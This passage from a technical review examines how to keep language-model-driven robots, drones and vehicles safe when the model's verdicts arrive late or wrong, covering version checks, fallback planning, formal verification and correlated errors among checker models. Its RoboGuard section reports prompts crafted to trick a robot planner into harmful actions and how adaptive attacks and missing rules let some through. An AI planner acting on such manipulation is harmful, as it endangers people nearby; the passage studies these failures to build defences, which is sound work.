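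Even a version number that covers only the relevant variables can be too sensitive. The researchers replayed a recording from a hydraulic test rig, with a command that required the pressure to stay below a limit. The pressure never reached the limit, but it changed constantly, and the check revoked 37 per cent of the commands. With a version number that increases only when the condition changes between true and false, the check revoked none. However, the store must then re-evaluate the registered conditions whenever their variables change. With 10,000 conditions, and updates that each affected a tenth of them, a typical update took 93 to 206 milliseconds to process, depending on how the store organised its data. The check uses old information during that time, so a more precise version number can lengthen the unprotected interval.

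Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, found the same trade-off in a database where software agents carry out operations such as restarting jobs and deleting files. They made 1,600 changes that left the intended operation safe. Checking a version for the whole system blocked the operation every time, and checking a version for only the database row it would change blocked it 80 per cent of the time. Testing the operation's conditions in the same step as its write blocked none. This method works like the interlock, so it would presumably let an operation through after a change had been made and undone.

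The version number also has to come from a reliable source. Zheng and colleagues tested a check that used the number the language model wrote in its proposal. In 44 per cent of its proposals, Phi-4-mini, a small model, wrote a different number from the one it had seen. For example, the model might write 18 when the row is at version 17. If a harmful change then moves the row to 18, the check passes. This check let unsafe writes through in 14.7 per cent of Phi-4-mini's decisions and 4.9 per cent of decisions across three models. When ordinary software recorded the number instead, no unsafe writes got through.

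Whether these checks are worthwhile depends on how often the state changes while a command waits. D'Agati and colleagues looked for such changes in the event log of a job shop, a factory that makes small custom orders. Fewer than 1 per cent of decisions became out of date within a minute, but 14 per cent did when the planner decided at the moment a machine became free. After an hour, the figure was between 5 and 43 per cent, depending on how the plant scheduled its work. The log comes from one plant and records times only to the minute, but the results suggest that version checks are most useful for commands that wait for a person or in a queue, and for state that changes quickly.

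### Repairs for software agents

Researchers have tested several ways to narrow the same gap in software agents. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) combined three: rewriting the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later, watching for risky pairs of steps, and merging such pairs into one operation. Together these cut the share of executed step sequences that were flawed from 12 to 8 per cent, but the benchmark had only 66 tasks, so the improvement amounts to about three tasks. The monitoring detected at most a quarter of the vulnerable sequences. Merging steps worked better, cutting the average gap from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds. For web-browsing agents, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, record changes to the page while the model plans and cancel the action if anything relevant has changed. This cut the number of test cases in which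 the agent acted on an outdated page from all 14 to none. The check took less than 0.05 seconds, but a harmless change such as a new advertisement can also cancel an action, and about 0.13 seconds remained unprotected. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could close this remaining gap by accepting an action together with a condition and carrying it out only if the condition still holds, much as the controller does with a version-conditional command. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes a narrower check for payments, which compares the recipient and amount the user approved with the request as it leaves the browser.

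### A language model as the last check

Suppose a vision-language model makes the last check before the conveyor restarts and takes half a second, about what Runwal and colleagues measured on one graphics card. The unprotected interval then lasts at least half a second. If something makes a restart unsafe once a minute on average, about one approved restart in 120 would be invalid by the time the model answered. With an interval of 2 milliseconds, it would be one in 30,000.

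After the model answers, the controller could instead compare the current version with the one recorded when the camera took the image. This works well if the state that the version covers seldom changes. If the line's mode changes six times an hour, a half-second wait makes the controller reject about one valid restart in 1,200. So a language model can be useful as an earlier check, provided the controller makes the last one. Unlike an expiry time such as the Freshness-Bounded Shield sets, the combination can also detect a sudden change that earlier readings gave no sign of.

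After the model approves a command, the controller can detect only changes in state that it owns. It will catch the operator's pause, but it won't catch a hand reaching into the conveyor unless a sensor reports it. Some commands also depend on state split between systems. For example, the controller may hold the line's mode while another system holds the product order. The controller can check the mode and execute the command without leaving time for the mode to change in between, but it has to rely on a copy of the order, which may be out of date.

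A fast check can also test only a limited set of conditions. XAIR accepts comparisons between a named variable and a fixed value, joined by "and". It has no "or", and it cannot express "for the last five seconds". The designers could add both, but "the operator has finished clearing the jam" would be harder to add because no variable records it.

Engineers can also leave a condition out. When a planner did not list the line's mode as a condition, XAIR released the restart after every pause, until the researchers made that condition compulsory for all restarts. Zheng and colleagues tested five hazards outside their listed conditions, such as deleting a file that another job had just begun to use, and the condition check missed all five every time. A version check caught three, because in those cases the change had altered the database row that the check covered. A version check can therefore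 catch a change that nobody thought to write a condition for, but only if the change affects recorded state that the version covers.

Versioning the camera image would cover everything in view, but the version would change with every frame. At ten frames a second, five new frames arrive while the model processes one, so the check would revoke every approval. To ignore harmless changes, the check would need a way to distinguish them from the ones that matter, which is the judgement the designers needed the language model to make.

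The closest thing to a fast semantic check is a smaller network trained to copy a large model's judgement, like the one Cheng and colleagues built. It can examine a much more recent image than a large model can, but it can check only for the kinds of hazard in its training data. The controller holds the definitive record of the line's mode, but no component holds one of a pedestrian's position. A camera image shows only where the pedestrian was when it was taken, so a faster check can shorten the unprotected interval for such hazards but cannot eliminate it.

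## Keeping the system safe while the verdict is pending

When designers can't eliminate the delay between check and action, they can still make it harmless. If the plant can reach a safe fallback at every moment until the slowest possible verdict arrives, a late verdict slows the system down but does not cause an accident.

### The recoverability condition

Let $R$ be the recovery region, a set of states in which the fallback can keep the plant safe indefinitely, such as parked off the road. Let $B$ be the larger set of states from which the fallback can bring the plant into $R$ without breaking the safety condition on the way. If a verdict can take up to $N$ control periods, the plant stays recoverable during the wait when

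$$x_{t+k} \in B \quad \text{for every } k = 0, 1, \dots, N,$$

whatever happens to the plant within the limits that its designers assumed.

The plant often has to change its behaviour to meet this condition. In the earlier example, a car travelling at 15 m/s detects debris 50 metres ahead and can brake at 6 m/s². At constant speed it can wait about 2.1 seconds for a verdict. If the model needs 3 seconds, the car can slow gently at 1.25 m/s² while it waits. It then covers 39.4 metres in those 3 seconds and slows to 11.25 m/s, from which it needs another 10.5 metres to stop. That is just enough. If the verdict is that the debris is harmless, the car is 5.6 metres behind where it would have been at constant speed and has to speed up again.

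This reasoning depends on three assumptions. The first is that $N$ is an upper limit, which a timer can enforce by starting the fallback if the language model has not answered after $N$ periods. The second is that the plant behaves as modelled. On a wet road where it can brake at only 4 m/s², the same car would need 55 metres to stop and would hit the debris. The third is that the recovery region is safe, which is doubtful if it means stopping in a motorway lane.

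To trigger the slowdown, a fast monitor also has to detect that the scene is unusual before the slow model has assessed it. The condition applies only while the verdict is pending, so a stale approval can still cause harm once the car has committed to acting on it.

### AESOP

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents AESOP, a controller built around this condition. It combines a fast detector, a slow language model and a planner that keeps several fallbacks feasible.

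Before a drone flies, AESOP stores a record of normal operation. An object detector turns each recorded image into a short text, such as "a bicycle tyre on the ground". An embedding model then turns the text into a vector, a list of numbers that lies close to the vectors of texts with similar meanings. In flight, AESOP does the same with each new image. If $e_t$ is the new vector and the $e_i$ are the stored ones, the simplest anomaly score is

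$$s_t = -\max_i \frac{e_i \cdot e_t}{\|e_i\|\,\|e_t\|}.$$

The fraction is 1 when two vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge, so a scene unlike anything in the record gets a high score. A score above a set threshold raises an alarm. On a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots, the detector made about 19 checks a second, and Sinha and colleagues say the whole system can run at about 10 cycles a second.

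Meanwhile the planner uses model predictive control. In every period it computes the best sequence of actions for the next few seconds and carries out only the first. AESOP's version computes one plan for the mission and one for each available fallback, such as landing in a field or car park. All the plans share their first action, so the drone can take it without losing its fallbacks. The fallback plans also share their first $N$ steps before branching towards their destinations.

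When the detector raises an alarm, AESOP sends a description of the scene to the language model, and the drone follows the shared part of its recovery plans, typically slowing down while it waits. The model outputs either a decision to continue or a choice of fallback. The recovery plans have not yet branched at that point, so the drone can still carry out any of them.

Sinha and colleagues prove three results, provided that the planner can find at least one recovery plan at the start:

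1. The drone always stays within its stated limits on position, speed and control.
2. At least one fallback is always available.
3. If the model picks a fallback, the drone reaches that recovery region by the end of the planning horizon, counted from the alarm, and can stay there.

The proof shows that if a recovery plan exists now, one will also exist in the next period. After taking the first step of the current plan, the drone can follow the rest and then stay in the recovery region. The theorem assumes that the language model answers within $N$ steps and that the drone moves exactly as predicted. It does not guarantee more than one fallback during normal flight, so the language model may have only one to choose from.

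### What the AESOP experiments tested

In 500 simulated flights, a danger appeared at a random moment and the planner allowed 1.5 seconds for the model's answer. The researchers counted how often the drone reached the fallback the model had chosen.

| Controller | Reached the chosen fallback |
|---|---|
| Starts planning a recovery only after the answer | 15% |
| Keeps recovery plans ready but ignores the delay | 23% |
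| AESOP | 100% |

The theorem predicts the perfect score when answers arrive in time. The 23 per cent is more informative. It shows that having a recovery plan at the moment of the alarm helps little if the drone flies on as normal until the answer comes, because by then it has often passed the point from which it could reach the chosen site.

A real drone, limited to 1 m/s, had to land on a red box. When another drone was already on it, the first one diverted to a blue box, and when both boxes were occupied, it hovered in a holding zone. When an unfamiliar keyboard on the floor set off the alarm, the drone slowed, the model classified the keyboard as harmless, and the drone landed as planned.

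These few flights also show that the theorem's assumptions may hold only approximately in practice. The researchers set the time limit at 4.3 seconds because 95 per cent of 500 test queries had finished by then. No query took longer than that during the flights, but AESOP had no rule for a late answer, and the researchers left that to future work. The planner's model also omitted the cushion of air that forms under a drone near a surface, which pushed the drone upwards as it tried to land on the blue box.

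The driving experiments tested whether AESOP could detect anomalies, such as a stop sign pictured on a billboard, but not whether a car could recover from them. The small embedding model used on the drone caught 69 per cent of the anomalies, with false alarms on 5 per cent of normal scenes. A much larger embedding model caught 95 per cent at the same false-alarm rate, but it took 0.32 seconds on the Jetson, more than three periods of a ten-hertz loop. Both results relied on corrected lists of the objects in each scene. With the object detector's own lists, the larger model's accuracy was at best 70 per cent. Missed anomalies matter because the theorem offers no protection against a semantic hazard that doesn't raise an alarm.

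These tests used GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which are long out of date. AESOP treats the language model as a replaceable component with a time limit, so a newer one could replace them. A faster model would let the drone slow down less, but the theorem does not cover whether the model picks the right fallback.

### Asking the slow questions first

*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, a system that queries its slow models before anything goes wrong. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), the earlier system, AESOP, selects a fallback, while FORTRESS generates one.

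During normal flight, FORTRESS uses a vision-language model to find places that fit a general description, such as "empty, horizontal building roofs", and stores their coordinates. It also uses a language model to list possible hazards, such as "near human" or "high temperature". An embedding model then measures how close descriptions of ordinary, safe scenes are to each hazard. FORTRESS later treats a place as dangerous if its description is unusually close to a hazard compared with those safe scenes. In a test with a walking robot, it treated "person" and "ladder" as safe separately but linked "person on a ladder" to the hazard "worker injury".

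| Step on the drone | Average time | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Find possible landing places | 5.8 s | Before the alarm |
| List what could go wrong | 3.7 to 15.7 s, depending on the model | Before the alarm |
| Set the thresholds | 3.9 to 5.4 s | Before the alarm |
| Check a place for danger | 0.011 s | After the alarm |
| Plan a path to a landing place | 1.28 s | After the alarm |

After the alarm, the drone no longer waits for a language model, but it still waits for a path to be planned. Ganai and colleagues prove that a drone stays safe if it follows a safe planned path with bounded error. Their theorem does not cover the planning time, during which a drone flying at 10 m/s would travel about 13 metres, so designers still need the recoverability condition for that interval.

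In simulation, FORTRESS produced safe plans for landing on roofs more than 90 per cent of the time and did better than a version of AESOP. Because that version had the same path planner as FORTRESS and lacked AESOP's own controller, the test shows the benefit of avoiding dangerous places but does not compare the two ways of handling delay. The danger check's performance also varied a lot with the embedding model. One model scored 97 per cent on invented descriptions of boat scenes, averaged over its accuracy on safe and unsafe ones. The same model scored 73 per cent on data from the walking robot, where another scored 90.

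Stored answers can also go stale. A roof that was empty when the model chose it may have people on it by the time of the alarm. To catch this, FORTRESS runs a fast object detector as the drone approaches and replans if the roof is no longer safe. This works for dangers that the detector can identify and that are similar to a category on the list.

### A plan that needs no answer

Black-Box Simplex, the design by Mehmood and colleagues in which even the backup controller is unverified, does not need a time limit for either controller. It always has a stored sequence of commands that will keep the plant safe without further decisions.

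In each control period, the complex controller proposes one command, and the backup controller extends it into a full sequence that ends in a safe condition. For a warehouse cart, the sequence might be "drive on for one period, then brake until stationary, then keep the brakes on". The decision module tests the whole sequence by simulating it or, if the plant is partly unpredictable, by calculating every state it could reach. If the new sequence passes, it replaces the stored one. If it fails, or the test takes too long, the cart carries out the next command from the stored sequence and starts to brake.

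The safety proof works by induction. The stored sequence is safe at the start, and the decision module replaces it only with another safe one, so the plant stays safe whatever the two controllers output. A module that rejected every new sequence would also satisfy this theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second result. If every command leaves a way to recover, and the backup controller and decision module find a safe sequence whenever one exists, the complex controller always keeps control.

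A language model's verdict could serve as an extra condition for accepting a new sequence. Suppose the model approves the next 8 metres of an aisle from an image taken as the cart moves, and starts on a new image as soon as it finishes the last. If each verdict takes $L$ seconds, the next one arrives $2L$ seconds after the first image. The cart must still be able to stop within the approved stretch at that moment, so with speed $v$ and deceleration $a$ it needs

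$$2vL + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le 8.$$

At $a = 1$ m/s² and $L = 1.5$ seconds, the cart can drive at 2 m/s. If the verdict takes 3 seconds, the limit falls to 1.2 m/s, and at 6 seconds it falls to 0.65 m/s. If no verdict arrives, the cart stops inside the approved stretch. With a slower model, the cart stays safe by driving more slowly, as the principle states, but only while the approved stretch stays clear.

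### Allowing for change during the wait

That last condition requires an assumption about how the scene can change. A shield like the one Alshiekh and colleagues designed could allow for late observations by working out every situation the plant might now be in and permitting only actions that are safe in all of them. This keeps the plant safe if the delay never exceeds its limit, the scene changes only in ways the shield's model allows, and the plant starts in a state from which a safe action exists.

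Suppose the cart drives at 2 m/s, brakes at 1 m/s² and may meet a worker walking towards it at up to 1.5 m/s. It takes 2 seconds and 2 metres to stop, and the worker can walk 3 metres in that time. With current observations, the cart can drive on until the worker is 5 metres away. If the observations are 1.5 seconds old, the gap may already have shrunk by 5.25 metres, so the cart must start braking when its observations show the worker 10.25 metres away. In an aisle 9 metres long, the shield would never let the cart drive at that speed with a worker at the other end.

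Malik (2026), in *CIPS*, calculates how long a system can rely on information before renewing it. Unlike the Freshness-Bounded Shield, which estimates how fast conditions change, Malik's method assumes a known upper limit on that rate. In the main example, one vehicle follows another and must stay at least 3 metres behind. The gap can shrink by at most 8.5 metres a second. At a gap of 20 metres, the follower can rely on the information for $(20 - 3)/8.5 = 2$ seconds. A renewal takes 0.1 seconds, so the follower must request it within 1.9 seconds.

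The follower checks the gap only every 0.3 seconds, and the gap can shrink by 2.55 metres between checks. Malik therefore sets the limit at 5.55 metres instead of 3. But the program that applies the theory requests a renewal only when a check finds the gap below this limit, which is later than the theorem allows. If the gap is 5.55 metres at one check, it may be 3 metres at the next and 2.15 metres when the renewal finishes. A limit of 6.4 metres would fix this, because it also covers the 0.1 seconds the renewal takes.

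Malik's second example has a more serious flaw because it counts only the larger of two errors that can combine. A drone may drift off course by $0.55t$ metres after $t$ seconds, and sensor noise may add as much as $0.95\sqrt{t}$ metres, while the limit is 1.5 metres. The larger error reaches the limit after about 2.5 seconds. If both errors push the drone in the same direction, their sum reaches it after 1 second. Even if they act at right angles, the combined error reaches it after 1.6 seconds.

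The theory also assumes that a renewal always restores safety, but a guardrail's renewal is a new verdict, which may be a rejection. The old approval should therefore expire while the plant can still reach its fallback. If an approval expires 5 seconds after its image is taken and the model takes 2 seconds to return a verdict, the system also needs to take a new image at least every 3 seconds to avoid a gap between approvals.

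### What each method has to assume

| Method | What it keeps ready | Time limit | What it assumes about the plant and scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| AESOP | Recovery plans that share their first $N$ steps | The model answers within $N$ steps | The plant moves as predicted and can stay in each recovery region |
| FORTRESS | Stored destinations and a list of possible dangers | None in the theorem, although planning takes over a second | Path-following errors have a known limit, and the plant can stay at its destination |
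| Black-Box Simplex | One command sequence that is safe indefinitely | None for the controllers | The model of the plant includes every disturbance that can occur |
| Shield for late observations | Actions that are safe in every possible current situation | Observations are never later than a set limit | The model includes every way the scene can change |
| CIPS | Information with an expiry time | Renewal takes a constant time | The safety margin shrinks no faster than a known rate |

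Black-Box Simplex seems the best starting point for a language-model guardrail, because a safe plan stays in force if the model does not answer. Its simple decision module still has to run on time. AESOP is more useful when the right fallback depends on what is wrong, because it keeps several fallbacks available while the model runs. Adding a timer and a default fallback to AESOP would combine both advantages, but the planner would have to keep that default available throughout.

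None of the methods can derive a safe recovery region from mathematics alone. Designers have to decide which conditions count as safe, and they usually choose a stopped state.

### When stopping is the wrong choice

"When in doubt, stop" works for a cart in a warehouse aisle, but it can be dangerous elsewhere. The examples below use illustrative figures.

| | Car at a railway crossing | Drone with little battery | Cooling pump that is off |
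|---|---|---|---|
| Question for the model | Is there room for the car beyond the tracks? | Is the landing pad safe? | Is anyone working on the pump? |
| Dangerous default | Stop, even on the tracks | Keep hovering | Leave the pump off and the heater on |
| Better fallback | Stop before the tracks, or clear them if it is too late to stop | Fly to a reserve landing site | Switch off the heater |
| Deadline | The last point at which the car can stop before the tracks | When the battery just covers the flight to the reserve site | When the heater must go off to avoid overheating |

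The car approaches the crossing at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 10 metres to stop. If the model takes 2 seconds to answer, the car has to take the image at least 30 metres before the tracks. Suppose the approval expires when the car is 4 metres away. Full braking would leave its front 6 metres into the crossing. If the crossing is 12 metres wide and the car is 5 metres long, it would clear the crossing in 2.1 seconds by driving on at the same speed. An approval to enter therefore has to cover the whole crossing, and its expiry must not trigger a stop once the car can no longer stop before the tracks.

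The drone has enough power for 90 seconds of flight, and the reserve site is 60 seconds away, so it can hover for 30 seconds at most. AESOP limits each wait to 4.3 seconds, so six full waits use 25.8 seconds, and a seventh would leave too little power to reach the site. Sinha and colleagues included hovering among their recovery regions, but it qualifies only in a model that leaves out the battery, because a real drone can't hover indefinitely.

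The equipment that the pump cools is at 80°C, must stay below 95°C and warms by half a degree a second while the pump is off. Rejecting the command to start the pump would let the equipment overheat in 30 seconds, while starting the pump could injure someone working on it. Switching off the heater avoids both dangers, but the temperature may rise another 5 degrees before it levels off, so the heater has to go off within 20 seconds. If the heat came from a chemical reaction that nobody could stop, there might be no safe way to wait for the model's verdict. The designers would then have to keep the model out of that decision and use something faster, such as a lock that physically prevents the pump from starting during maintenance.

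Holding the last action is no safer as a general rule. A car travelling at 10 m/s that keeps accelerating at 2 m/s² for 3 seconds reaches 16 m/s and covers 39 metres in that time. With brakes that manage 6 m/s², its stopping distance grows from about 8 metres to 21. Black-Box Simplex repeats its last stored command indefinitely, but only after checking that this is safe. A command to keep a parked car's brakes on passes that check, while a command to keep accelerating does not.

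### Writing a timeout rule

A timeout rule has to specify the action for each phase of the operation, because the right action changes as the plant moves. For the car, it changes 10 metres before the tracks. The deadline should also depend on the plant's state, such as its speed, battery charge or temperature. A fixed 2-second limit would be needlessly short for the pump and could be too long for a car already close to the crossing.

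The timer should start when the camera takes the image and keep running if the model's software crashes. For this reason, Mehmood and colleagues suggest putting unverified controllers on separate hardware, with a default command sequence in case they produce nothing. The fallback must never wait for the model's approval.

The rule also has to limit the total waiting time. If every alarm allows the drone another 4.3 seconds, the battery can run down even though each wait stays within its limit.

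Finally, the rule must cover answers that arrive after the deadline. Suppose the approval arrives after the car has begun to brake for the crossing. The model approved crossing at 10 m/s with the space beyond the tracks empty, but the car is now slower and another vehicle may have taken the space. The system should discard the late approval and query the model again with a new image. It should return control to the planner only if the new approval arrives while the car can still stop before the tracks.

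## What can be verified about a verdict

Timers and fallbacks protect the plant from late verdicts but not from wrong ones. If the model misreads an aisle and approves the cart's entry in time, the cart drives in. Engineers can check four things about a verdict, and only the first two can be proved.

| What engineers check | Example for the warehouse cart | Best available evidence |
|---|---|---|
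| The answer is well formed | The output is exactly "approve" or "reject" | Proof |
| The action obeys a formal rule | The cart stays below 0.5 m/s within 3 metres of an occupied ladder | Proof, if the recorded state is correct |
| The rule expresses what people meant | The manager meant 0.5 m/s by "slowly" | Human review and testing |
| The verdict is true | The aisle really is safe to enter | Measurement |

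Software can guarantee a verdict's form by letting the model generate only the tokens for "approve" and "reject". But this forces the model to choose even when the image is too dark to judge. Zheng and colleagues want learned components to report "unknown" in such cases, which a gate can treat as a rejection.

For the second check, an ordinary program compares the action with the rule and the recorded state, and engineers can prove that program correct. But if the perception software has labelled the ladder as shelving, the cart passes the check even when it drives past the ladder at 2 m/s. A record can be in the right format and still be false, so Zheng and colleagues want engineers to verify the conversion from images to symbols separately.

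A person still has to judge whether a rule expresses what people meant, as with the manager's "slowly". Engineers can also try a draft rule on recorded scenes, but the recordings may not include the case where the rule goes wrong.

### Proofs about neural networks

Researchers can prove some properties of neural networks. Suppose a tiny network computes a danger score from the brightness of two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$:

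$$s = \max(0,\; 2x_1 - x_2) - 0.5.$$

The network raises an alarm if $s$ is positive. If $x_1$ lies between 0.7 and 0.8 and $x_2$ between 0.2 and 0.3, then $2x_1 - x_2$ lies between 1.1 and 1.4, and $s$ between 0.6 and 0.9. The network therefore raises an alarm for all of the infinitely many inputs in that range. Real tools pass such bounds through many layers. The bounds widen along the way, so some tools split the problem into smaller cases and bound each one separately.

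According to Zheng and colleagues, these methods work on networks of the size often used for control and perception, including ones that label each part of an image. Researchers have also verified a learned emergency-braking controller together with a model of the car. But large foundation models, which include language models, are very hard to verify because of their size and because their outputs are partly random. Zheng and colleagues recommend verifying the rules, interfaces and conversions around such a model instead of trying to prove the model correct.

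The main obstacle is the lack of a specification, and more computing power would not remove it. Proving that every approval is correct would require a formal definition of all the images in which the aisle is unsafe. If engineers could write that definition as a practical program, they would not need the language model.

A narrower proof might show that small changes in brightness never alter the verdict on a particular image. This is useful if the verdict is right, but if the model wrongly approved the original image, the proof means it would also approve every slightly brighter or darker version.

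### RoboGuard

RoboGuard's check of an action can be proved correct, but the step that writes the rules for that check cannot. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, in which one language model plans the robot's actions and a separate one writes the safety rules. The second model never sees the user's instructions, so a malicious user cannot use them to make it drop a rule.

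Before the robot starts, its designers supply general rules in words, such as "do not harm anyone", and a list of the actions the robot can take. The robot builds a map of regions and objects as it moves. The rule-writing model reads the map, reasons step by step and turns each general rule into temporal logic. If the map shows a person in region 2, the model might write a rule that the robot must never enter region 2.

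An ordinary program joins these rules into one formula, $\phi_{\text{safe}}$, and converts it into an automaton, a small machine that changes state with each action. Suppose a plan visits region 1 and then region 2, and the first action leaves the automaton in an acceptable state but the second moves it to a state that means a violation. The program rejects the plan and enforces the safety rules instead. If a plan ends with the automaton in an acceptable state, the robot carries it out unchanged.

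Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the result always satisfies $\phi_{\text{safe}}$, whatever plan the first model proposes, even if an attacker controls that model completely. But if the rule-writing model omits region 2 from $\phi_{\text{safe}}$, the theorem still holds while the robot drives towards the person. The researchers acknowledge that safety depends on whether the generated rules match what the designer would consider safe in that setting.

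The simulated tests used prompts designed to trick the planner into harmful actions, with 210 trials for each method of attack. Under the strongest prepared attack, the robot executed 92.3 per cent of unsafe plans without the guardrail and 2.3 per cent with it. The share rose to 5.2 per cent when the attacker could also see how the guardrail worked and adapt. The robot still completed all the harmless tasks.

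These results against manipulation are impressive but less informative about ordinary use. When users asked for the same harmful actions without trying to trick it, the unguarded planner complied only 1.3 per cent of the time. The tests also do not measure how often the rule-writing model would miss a hazard that no attacker caused, such as a wet floor.

The remaining failures came from missing or inadequate rules, as the theorem implies. In some scenes, for example, the model had to recognise that an everyday tool could also be a weapon. The rules also depend on the map. In one test on a real robot, the map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore and wrote a rule about people only after the robot had detected one.

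*LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025) takes a more cautious approach by leaving the safety rules to experts. A language model studies completed runs and proposes rules that make the robot more efficient, such as "do not make a tool you already have". A program checks each action against both sets of rules. If an efficiency rule keeps blocking the planner, the system deletes it, because the rule may well be wrong. Deleting safety rules this way would remove protection where the planner most often attempts something dangerous.

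### What a clean test record shows

Since nobody can prove that the verdicts are true, engineers have to measure how often they are false. Suppose a model misses a fraction $q$ of hazards. The chance that it catches all of $n$ independent test hazards is $(1-q)^n$. This chance falls to 5 per cent when

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

which statisticians call the rule of three. If a model catches 3,000 hazards out of 3,000, engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence that its miss rate is at most about 0.1 per cent. With a single miss, the limit rises to about 0.16 per cent.

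All 3,000 cases have to be hazards, because a scene without a hazard does not test whether the model would miss one. If one check in 10,000 involves a hazard and an observer makes two checks a second, the observer would need about 4,200 hours to encounter 3,000 hazards. Engineers therefore usually have to stage or select hazards, and the limit then applies only to hazards like those.

The cases also have to be independent. RoboGuard stopped all 35 attempts to make a real robot misbehave using the strongest prepared attack. If those attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its failure rate at about 9 per cent. But they were five rewordings of each of seven requests. If all the rewordings of a request would succeed or fail together, there were only seven independent trials, and the limit is 35 per cent.

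Conformal prediction uses past cases to set an alarm threshold with a known miss rate. Suppose a model gives each scene a danger score, and engineers have its scores for 999 hazards. They set the alarm to sound at or above the tenth-lowest of these scores. If there are no ties, a new hazard's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The alarm misses the new hazard only if its score takes one of the lowest ten places, so the chance of a miss is 1 per cent.

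This works no matter how poor the model is. But a poor model will give some hazards very low scores, so the threshold will also be low and the alarm will sound for many harmless scenes. The 1 per cent is also an average. If nine in ten hazards occur by day and the model misses none of them, it can miss 10 per cent of the hazards at night and still meet the target.

The method relies on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. This is plausible if engineers draw all the cases at random from the same warehouse in the same month. It fails if the cart moves to another building or the camera lens gets dirty. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes versions that tolerate some change, with a guarantee that weakens as the new cases drift from the old ones.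 To use that guarantee, engineers need an upper limit on the drift.

Testing becomes impractical when the required failure rate is very low. A common target for a catastrophic failure in an airliner is a rate below one per billion flight hours. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, engineers would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years of continuous flight by 1,000 aircraft. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1993), conclude that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software at this level. Their conclusion covers ordinary programs. Language models also change often, and Bensalem and colleagues point out that engineers have to measure the failure rates again whenever they replace the model.

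### Checkers that share mistakes

Butler and Finelli also reject the shortcut of using two checkers and assuming that their errors are independent. Under that assumption, if each checker misses one hazard in 1,000, both miss the same hazard only once in a million. Engineers would then need thousands of tests of each checker instead of millions of tests of the pair. But experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates. Confirming it directly would take about as many tests as measuring the pair from the start.

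The assumption that failures are independent has already failed in tests on ordinary programs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports an experiment on the practice of having separate teams write versions of a program and letting the versions vote. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities wrote the same missile-defence program without communicating, and the researchers ran each version on a million random inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. The engineer Jack Ganssle quotes the paper's conclusion, which rejects independence at the 99 per cent confidence level for this particular problem. Supporters of the method criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

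*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents as the programmers. Of 69 programs, 48 passed an initial screening. At least two of these failed together on 429 of the million inputs, while about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. The researchers traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

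A majority vote among three programs still cut failures by about two-thirds, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131. If the failures had been independent, three programs with the same average failure rate would have failed together on fewer than one input in a million, and voting would have removed almost all failures.

Language models also share errors when they answer questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. On another set, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

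Kim and colleagues also had models grade each other. The graders overrated models weaker than themselves, because they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same answers. A guardrail can make the same mistake by approving a bad action that it would have proposed.

These figures do not translate directly into failure rates for a gate. A gate has only two verdicts, so any two models that are wrong about the same scene necessarily agree. What matters is how often they are wrong about the same scenes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families. The models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, for example whether the second followed from the first. Kohli calculated the average correlation $\bar\phi$ between the models' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. The number of independent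 votes that $k$ models are worth is then

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

Nine models with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent models. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that number above about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model.

Kohli used the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer and drew a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings. But on an easier task, where the vote was right 88.7 per cent of the time, the nine models still counted as only about 2.5 independent votes.

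A safety gate could require unanimous approval instead of a majority, so that one dissenting model can stop a dangerous action. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best model's 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, so the majority often outvoted a correct model.

Requiring unanimous approval causes more false alarms. If each of nine models wrongly rejects 1 per cent of safe actions, together they may reject up to 9 per cent. Unanimous approval also does not prove that an action is safe. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, whereas independent models with the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong when they all agreed.

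A second checker of a different kind is probably worth more than another language model. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues that average measures of independence can hide the value of a symbolic verifier, a program that checks answers by formal logic, because it may help only in the few cases where one vote decides the result. But different checkers may all apply the same bad rule. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes this problem in software testing, where models, however many and varied, check a program against a specification that they did not write and must take as given.

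### When the same scene gets different verdicts

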